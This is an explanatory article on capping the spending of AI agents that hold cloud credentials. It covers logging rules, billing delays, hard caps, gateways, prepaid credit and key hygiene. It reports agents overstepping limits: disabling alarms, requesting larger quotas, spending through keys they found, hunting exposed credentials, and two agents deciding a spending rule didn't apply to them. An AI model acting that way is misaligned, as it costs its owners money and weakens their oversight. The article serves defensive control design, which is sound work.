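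### Legal duties and draft standards

The logging duty in the EU's AI Act is narrower than this arrangement. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires companies that supply or use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

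An agent that runs airflow simulations probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to the invented firm. Even where they apply, Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the log. A company could presumably meet the basic requirement with a log that its own agent can switch off, although a regulator might object on other grounds.

More detailed standards are being developed. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and a European logging standard was awaiting approval in September. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working draft on agent identity that would require tamper-evident audit records. At a minimum, these records would include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met this minimum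 could show that the airflow agent had asked for a higher quota without showing that it wanted 5,000 processors. Zhao wants future standards to require a second, independent record for each type of important action, and regular comparison of the two records.

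## Spending limits that hold against an agent with administrative access

A protected log would show the airflow firm how the agent spent $15,000, but preventing the spending requires a limit that acts quickly and that the agent's credentials can't lift. A budget alert in the agent's own account is too slow, and the agent's credentials can disable it.

### Why an untouched alert can arrive too late

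A provider checks each request for a machine as it comes in, so it can log the request within minutes. The cost takes longer to appear because the provider has to measure the use and price it. On AWS, a log entry typically arrives in about five minutes, but AWS promises only to refresh billing data at least once a day. On Google Cloud, actual costs usually appear within a day but can take longer, which Google attributes to the complexity of its billing systems.

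Azure may be the slowest of the three. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial*, cost data is typically available within 8 to 24 hours, and Azure checks budgets against it every 24 hours, so an alert could arrive up to two days after spending passes the threshold. If the airflow firm used Azure and the agent left the $2,000 alert alone, spending would pass the threshold at five on Saturday morning and the alert might not arrive until five on Monday morning, four hours before the deadline.

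Charges can also keep appearing after all services have stopped. A reply in *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis* quotes Google's warning that some usage may not have reached the billing system by then. A bill that rises after a shutdown doesn't necessarily mean that the shutdown failed.

An alarm on log entries for new machines avoids most of this delay. InfoQ recommends setting one up before giving an agent its first credential. The alarm doesn't show what the machines will cost, and it also goes off for legitimate machines, so the airflow firm might set it to trigger only when the agent has more than 100 processors running.

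Somebody still has to respond to the alarm. If it went off at 9:05 on Friday evening and the engineer saw it at 10:00 the next morning, the machines would already have cost about $3,250. The message may also go to the wrong people. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes a researcher at the security company Forcepoint who says that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review how agents work.

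### How much an agent can spend before it is stopped

Let *r* be the highest rate at which the agent can spend, *d* the delay before somebody detects the spending, *s* the time it then takes to stop it, and *H* the amount left under a hard cap. The most the firm can lose is

loss ≤ min(*r* × (*d* + *s*), *H*)

Without a hard cap, only the first term applies.

The DN42 network scan cost $6,531.30 in about 24 hours, or $272 an hour on average. The table uses that rate to estimate the cost of different delays, assuming that stopping the machines takes 30 minutes.

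| How the owner finds out | Detection delay | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on new machines | 15 minutes | $204 |
| Budget alert, half a day late | 12 hours | $3,402 |
| Budget alert, a full day late | 24 hours | $6,667 |
| Monthly bill, after the agent has removed the alarms | 30 days | About $196,000 |
| Monthly bill, but with $500 left under a hard cap | 30 days | $500 |

With a full day's delay, the whole $6,531 is gone before anyone starts to respond, and the response adds another $136.

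Removing an alarm increases *d* to the time until the owner receives some other signal, such as a card charge or the monthly bill, while the agent keeps spending at the same rate. The agent can do a lot of damage by silencing only the fast signals. An alarm triggered by the removal, and run from the separate log account, would reduce *d* to minutes again.

The calculation gives an upper bound only if *r* is the highest possible rate. The DN42 agent deployed its machines several times, so it was probably spending more than $272 an hour by the end of the day. An owner planning ahead should set *r* to the quota multiplied by the price, plus charges the quota doesn't cover, such as network traffic. For the airflow firm's original 100 processors, *r* is the $5 an hour worked out earlier, plus those charges.

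Caps also take time to act. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) reports that Google's caps on AI services trigger within minutes. If a cap took ten minutes, an agent would overshoot by about $45 at the DN42 rate, and by more than $8,000 at the rate of the accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour. Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they are willing to spend. That margin is sensible for the DN42 agent but far too small for the accounting agent.

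### A stolen key that cost $14,000 in a day

Charges for AI models can build up faster than most small companies would expect. The three-person agency mentioned earlier had been experimenting with a chatbot on Amazon Bedrock that was supposed to use Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and it expected to pay less than $100. The attackers who stole its keys ran up $14,000 in a day, an average of $583 an hour, which is more than the agency normally paid AWS in three years.

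According to InfoQ, two default settings made the damage worse. The stolen keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that customers used to turn on individual models. The attackers could therefore use any model on the service, however expensive.

A thief who mines cryptocurrency has to start machines and wait for them to produce coins, but a thief with access to a model can resell it immediately without running any machines. A low processor quota wouldn't have helped the agency, because the attackers weren't using its processors.

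The thieves were people, but an agent with the same keys could have spent the money just as fast. If someone had detected the use after 15 minutes and revoked the keys 30 minutes later, the loss would have been about $440 at the average rate. An automatic response to a budget alert could have come too late to prevent any of the loss. The agency could have reduced *r* by limiting the keys to Haiku when it created them.

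### Who enforces each limit and who can lift it

| Limit | Who enforces it, and when | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget alert | Nobody. It only sends a message | Anyone who can edit the budget |
| Automatic response to an alert | The provider, after cost data arrives | Anyone who can edit the budget or the permissions behind the response |
| Quota | The provider, when the agent requests a machine | The provider, sometimes automatically, when an administrator asks |
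| Organisation-level ban on expensive machine types | The provider, when the agent requests a machine | An administrator of the management account |
| Google's spending cap | Google, within minutes for AI services | Anyone with permission to configure caps on the project or billing account |
| AWS's spend limit | AWS, when the project's spending reaches it | The project owner |
| Limit on a key or user at a gateway | The gateway, before it passes on a request | The gateway's administrator |
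| Prepaid balance without automatic top-up | The seller, when the balance runs out | Anyone who can buy credit or turn on top-ups |
| Card limit | The card issuer, when the seller charges the card | Whoever manages the card |

How well a limit holds depends on where the owner puts it. If the airflow firm creates its budget in the management account, the budget can track the agent's account, but the agent can't edit the budget. According to AWS, the agent couldn't see the budget either unless the firm gave it access to the management account.

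The firm could attach a budget response that uses an organisation-level policy to block new machines in the agent's account. According to AWS's *Configuring a budget action*, only a management account can apply such a policy as a budget response, so the agent couldn't lift it. But while a budget in the management account can block new machines in another account, AWS doesn't let it stop machines already running there. If the agent had started all 5,000 processors on Friday evening, they would keep running after the policy took effect some time over the weekend.

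To stop them, the firm would need its own program that has a credential for the agent's account and is triggered by log entries instead of costs. Forcepoint calls for similar "circuit breakers" for agents. The organisation-level policy would also have to prevent the agent from changing the program's permissions, or the agent could disable the program like any other control in the account.

**Bans on machine types.** A ban takes effect before any money is spent, and it doesn't depend on cost data. Limiting an agent to small machines caps the damage only if something also limits how many it can start. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the agency's case, argues that the restriction to small machines caps the damage, but the DN42 agent could have replaced its five large machines with 60 machines of four processors each, probably at a similar price. A ban is more useful against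 machines that cost far more per hour, such as those with graphics processors for AI work. Combined with a quota and a ban on regions the firm doesn't use, it gives the firm a reliable figure for *r*.

**Caps set by the provider.** Google's caps have some protection against quiet changes. Google always warns billing administrators and project owners at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, and nobody can change the recipients. Anyone who wants to edit or delete a cap while it is blocking a service has to lift it first, and a lifted cap shows as "Lifted" for the rest of the month. But lifting a cap takes one click, and moving the project to a different billing account deletes its caps. Permission to configure caps is separate from other budget permissions, so the firm can give the agent a custom role that leaves it out.

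The owner should set AWS's spend limit before the agent starts work, because AWS won't accept a limit below its estimate of the project's likely spending. That estimate depends partly on what is already running, so an owner who discovered 5,000 processors running and tried to set a $100 limit would have to stop some of them first.

**Limits at a gateway.** A gateway is a service that sits between an agent and the AI models it uses. The agent's key works only at the gateway, which tracks the agent's spending. The dollar limits that AWS announced for Bedrock in December 2026 are part of such a gateway. According to Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, the gateway enforces them before a request reaches the model. The owner can choose between an alert and an automatic stop, so a budget at the gateway isn't necessarily a cap.

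Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, a tutorial from a company that runs internet infrastructure, shows how to set such limits on individual keys. In its example, each engineer's key triggers a warning at $300 a month and stops working at $400. Only users with Fastly's highest role can open the settings. This setup suits cases where an agent has administrative access to a cloud account, because the agent's cloud permissions give it no rights at Fastly.

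The tutorial also limits each key to 500 requests a minute, but this does much less to control spending. At the Codex session's average of 24 cents a request, 500 requests a minute would cost $7,200 an hour. The accounting agent's 15,000 calls might not have triggered the limit, since they would have averaged about 250 a minute if spread over most of an hour.

Before AWS announced its gateway, companies could build something similar. *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two versions. One reads billing data and costs about $3.50 a month. Its estimated reaction time of about an hour seems optimistic, because AWS promises only a daily refresh of that data. The other reads Bedrock's usage logs, costs about $15.50 a month and reacts almost immediately.

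The faster version relies on the usage log to count spending. If an agent turned off the log, the program would presumably stop counting and never enforce the limit, even if the agent hadn't touched a budget. A firm that uses this version should protect the log with an organisation-level policy and block model use whenever entries stop arriving.

### Prepaid credit and payment cards

Prepaid credit is one of the simplest hard limits. When the balance runs out, the seller refuses further requests. A participant in the discussion of the Codex incident quotes the error OpenAI's service returns when the credit balance is exhausted. Since the seller deducts each charge from money it already holds, the customer should owe little or nothing beyond the balance.

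Automatic top-ups undo a spending limit. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, three top-ups of $114.99, $110.74 and $103.52 each refilled the balance and let the agent's programs continue.

A card limit can restore the cap. If the developer had paid for the service with a separate card with a $150 limit, the issuer would have approved the first top-up and declined the other two, leaving the programs with about $214 less to spend. An agent with full control of the OpenAI account could have turned top-ups on or raised their maximum, but it couldn't have changed the card's limit without access to the card issuer.

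The same card would give much weaker protection for a cloud account, because cloud providers usually charge for use after it has happened. By the time the card issuer declines a $15,000 charge, the firm has already used $15,000 of computing and still owes the money, even if the provider eventually suspends the service. A low card limit could also make an ordinary bill fail, which might interrupt services unrelated to the agent.

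Payment schemes designed for agents have a similar restriction. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, lets an agent pay with a token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The token is a good limit for an agent that buys a software licence or a fixed amount of credit, but it doesn't limit an agent that starts machines in an account its owner already pays for. Starting a machine isn't a separate purchase, so no payment request reaches Stripe.

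A card limit therefore helps the airflow firm mainly where the agent uses prepaid services. The firm should not treat the limit as a cap on its AWS bill.

### A second key, account or provider

Every limit covers a particular key, user, project or account, so it doesn't stop an agent that finds another way to pay. In the Codex case, a lower subscription limit wouldn't have saved the developer any money, because the agent was spending through other keys.

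An agent with several ways to spend money can spend up to the sum of their limits. Three keys with $100 limits allow $300, and a fourth key with no limit leaves total spending uncapped. An agent with administrative access may also be able to create more keys, in which case a limit on one key doesn't cap its spending. The limit should therefore apply to the whole account, or the agent should lose the right to create keys.

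The developer now explicitly tells agents not to use metered services or make paid external calls, and to record their progress and stop when they reach a usage limit. This is better than the original instructions and might well have prevented the charges, but it still depends on the agent understanding the rule, remembering it through a long job and choosing to follow it. The two agents in OpenAI's first case discussed a similar rule and concluded, for a while, that it didn't apply.

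Removing the key works whatever the agent concludes, because a program can't spend through a service that won't accept its credentials. The developer pointed out that Codex's own warning about its usage limit couldn't have helped. Nothing stopped the agent's separate programs from using a key they could read, so the limit had to be on the key itself.

After the incident, the developer commented out the keys in the configuration file, checked for other copies, stopped the agent's processes and replaced the keys. Commenting out a key makes the application ignore it, but an agent can still read it in the file. Replacing the key cuts off the agent's access, provided the provider cancels the old key and the owner stores the new one where the agent can't read it.

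Sometimes the application needs its key and can't be moved. The developer suggests making such keys work only from the server's IP address. An agent on the developer's computer could then read the key but not use it, though an agent on the server could still do both. The developer also recommends a separate key for each service. That doesn't limit spending by itself, but it would have shown how much of the Google bill came from the agent.

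An agent can also spend outside a gateway's budget if its administrator role lets it call Bedrock directly. To prevent this, the firm would need to block direct calls from the agent's account and ensure that only the gateway holds a credential for the models.

An inventory of keys will never be complete, and an agent that searches for exposed credentials, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, may find some that belong to someone else. The owner can at least remove any keys from the folder where the agent works.

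### When a hard cap stops a live service

Many companies avoid hard caps because a cap that stops a runaway agent can also stop their website. Help Net Security notes that the traffic that makes an app worth keeping online also uses up its budget. A successful product launch could trigger the cap, and so could an outsider who deliberately sent the site enough traffic.

AWS's documentation describes reaching a spend limit as disruptive and recommends the limits for experiments, learning and test environments, or for live services whose owners can accept a brief pause. Some resources may need a manual restart after a pause. If the owner does nothing for 90 days after a project is paused, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

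Google's narrower caps don't delete anything, but the blocked service can take up to an hour to recover after someone lifts the cap.

Willison's answer, that errors are better than a huge bill, is probably right for small companies. It is less convincing for a large online shop that loses $50,000 in sales for every hour it is offline. Such a shop could reasonably leave its main site without a hard cap, but it has much less reason to leave its agents without one.

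If the airflow firm runs its customer website in one account and the agent in another, a cap on the agent's account can stop the simulations without affecting the website. The batch might then be late, which is acceptable for most firms. This only works if the website doesn't depend on anything in the agent's account, such as a database the agent set up and somebody later started using for the website. The accounts also need separate limits, because an agent that used up a shared budget could stop the website too.

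Staged limits give the owner a chance to act before anything stops. AWS offers optional controls that can block new resources about seven days before a project would reach its limit, pause idle resources at about five days, and pause the most expensive active ones at about four. These stages are designed for spending that grows gradually. At $250 an hour, the airflow agent would use up a $1,000 limit in four hours, so the controls might all take effect at once or not take effect at all.

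The last stage can also do permanent damage. When AWS pauses an expensive machine, it saves copies of the attached disks and terminates the machine, so the owner has to launch a new one. If the most expensive resource is reserved capacity for a custom AI model on Bedrock, AWS deletes both the capacity and the trained model, and the owner has to train the model again. A firm that turns this control on should know which resources it can rebuild.

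Fastly's gap between a $300 warning and a $400 stop has the same problem with speed. At the DN42 rate, an agent would spend the last $100 in 22 minutes. A useful gap is at least *r* × *s*, the amount the agent can spend while somebody responds. With a 30-minute response time, that is $136, so the warning would have to come at about $260. If nobody responds at night, no reasonable gap is wide enough and the firm has to rely on the stop.

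When the agent needs more money, it can ask for a higher limit, but only a person with a separate credential can approve the increase. The drawback for the airflow firm is that the engineer may be asleep when the agent asks, and the deadline is Monday morning.

One solution is to approve a fixed amount for each task before it starts. A participant in the Codex discussion suggested this instead of a warning for every charge, which people would soon click through. The developer liked the idea, explaining that the objection was to an agent deciding to spend money, not to it spending money. The engineer at the airflow firm could approve $3,000 on Friday evening, enough for 1,000 processors at five cents an hour each until Monday morning. If the agent calculated that this wouldn't finish the batch, it could say so before the engineer went home.

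An approval for $3,000 should set a limit of that amount at the gateway or in the management account. The agent then can't spend more than $3,000 through that route, apart from any overshoot. If the limit is only in the agent's instructions, the agent can exceed it.

Companies that sell these controls have their own reasons to promote them. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said at the gateway's launch that some customers had paused promising agent projects because they weren't confident about the cost. If he is right, a dependable cap could lead companies to give agents more work. Each company would then have more agents to limit, and the total of their caps would matter more than any single cap.
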